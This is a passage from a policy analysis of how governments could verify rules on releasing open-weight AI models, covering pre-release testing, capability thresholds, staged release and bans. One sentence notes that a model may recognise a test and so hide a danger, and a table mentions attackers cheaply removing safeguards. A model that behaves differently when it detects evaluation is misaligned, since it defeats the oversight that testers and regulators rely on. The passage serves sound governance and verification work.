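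Outside testers can also show that testing came before release by publishing their results before the model is released, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. But they tested a hosted service, so someone still had to check that the released model behaved the same way.

None of this shows that a test affected the decision to publish. To establish that, a government would need people inside the company, such as auditors who can read internal messages or employees with legal protection if they report a violation. A threshold registered in advance would help, because outsiders could see whether a developer had published a model that exceeded it. If the developer withheld a model, it would be harder to tell why, since the reason may have been commercial.

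A repeated test can still miss a danger if the model recognises the test, though people who have the weights can also look for the danger by fine-tuning the model and examining its internal calculations.

A ban on publishing any weights would be simpler to check, because every public upload by a developer would break it. But the serious proposals would bar only dangerous models, and a government would need capability tests to identify them. Foreign governments could not repeat those tests on weights that stayed private. They also might not notice if a developer gave the weights to a customer or an ally. If a model appeared online anonymously, its developer could claim that someone had stolen it.

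| Obligation | What anyone can check once weights are public | What requires inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Whether the reported scores are accurate | Whether a bad result would have stopped the release |
| Tamper-resistance test | How cheaply an attacker can remove the safeguards | Which attacks the developer tried and what it changed afterwards |
| Capability ceiling | Whether the published model exceeds the limit | Whether the developer knew before publishing |
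| Staged release | When each stage began | Who had early access and what they found |
| Full restriction | Whether the published model was one the rule barred | Private transfers and the abilities of withheld models |

Outsiders can detect most violations only after publication, when nobody can recall the weights. The rules therefore have to deter violations, which is harder when they are strict. In the three-country example, a developer in B that ignored the staging rule and published in month 6 would beat A's developers by one month. If it ignored a ban covering A and B, it would have the only open model with that capability for six months, until developers in C caught up. A ban would need much heavier penalties than staged release to make cheating unprofitable.
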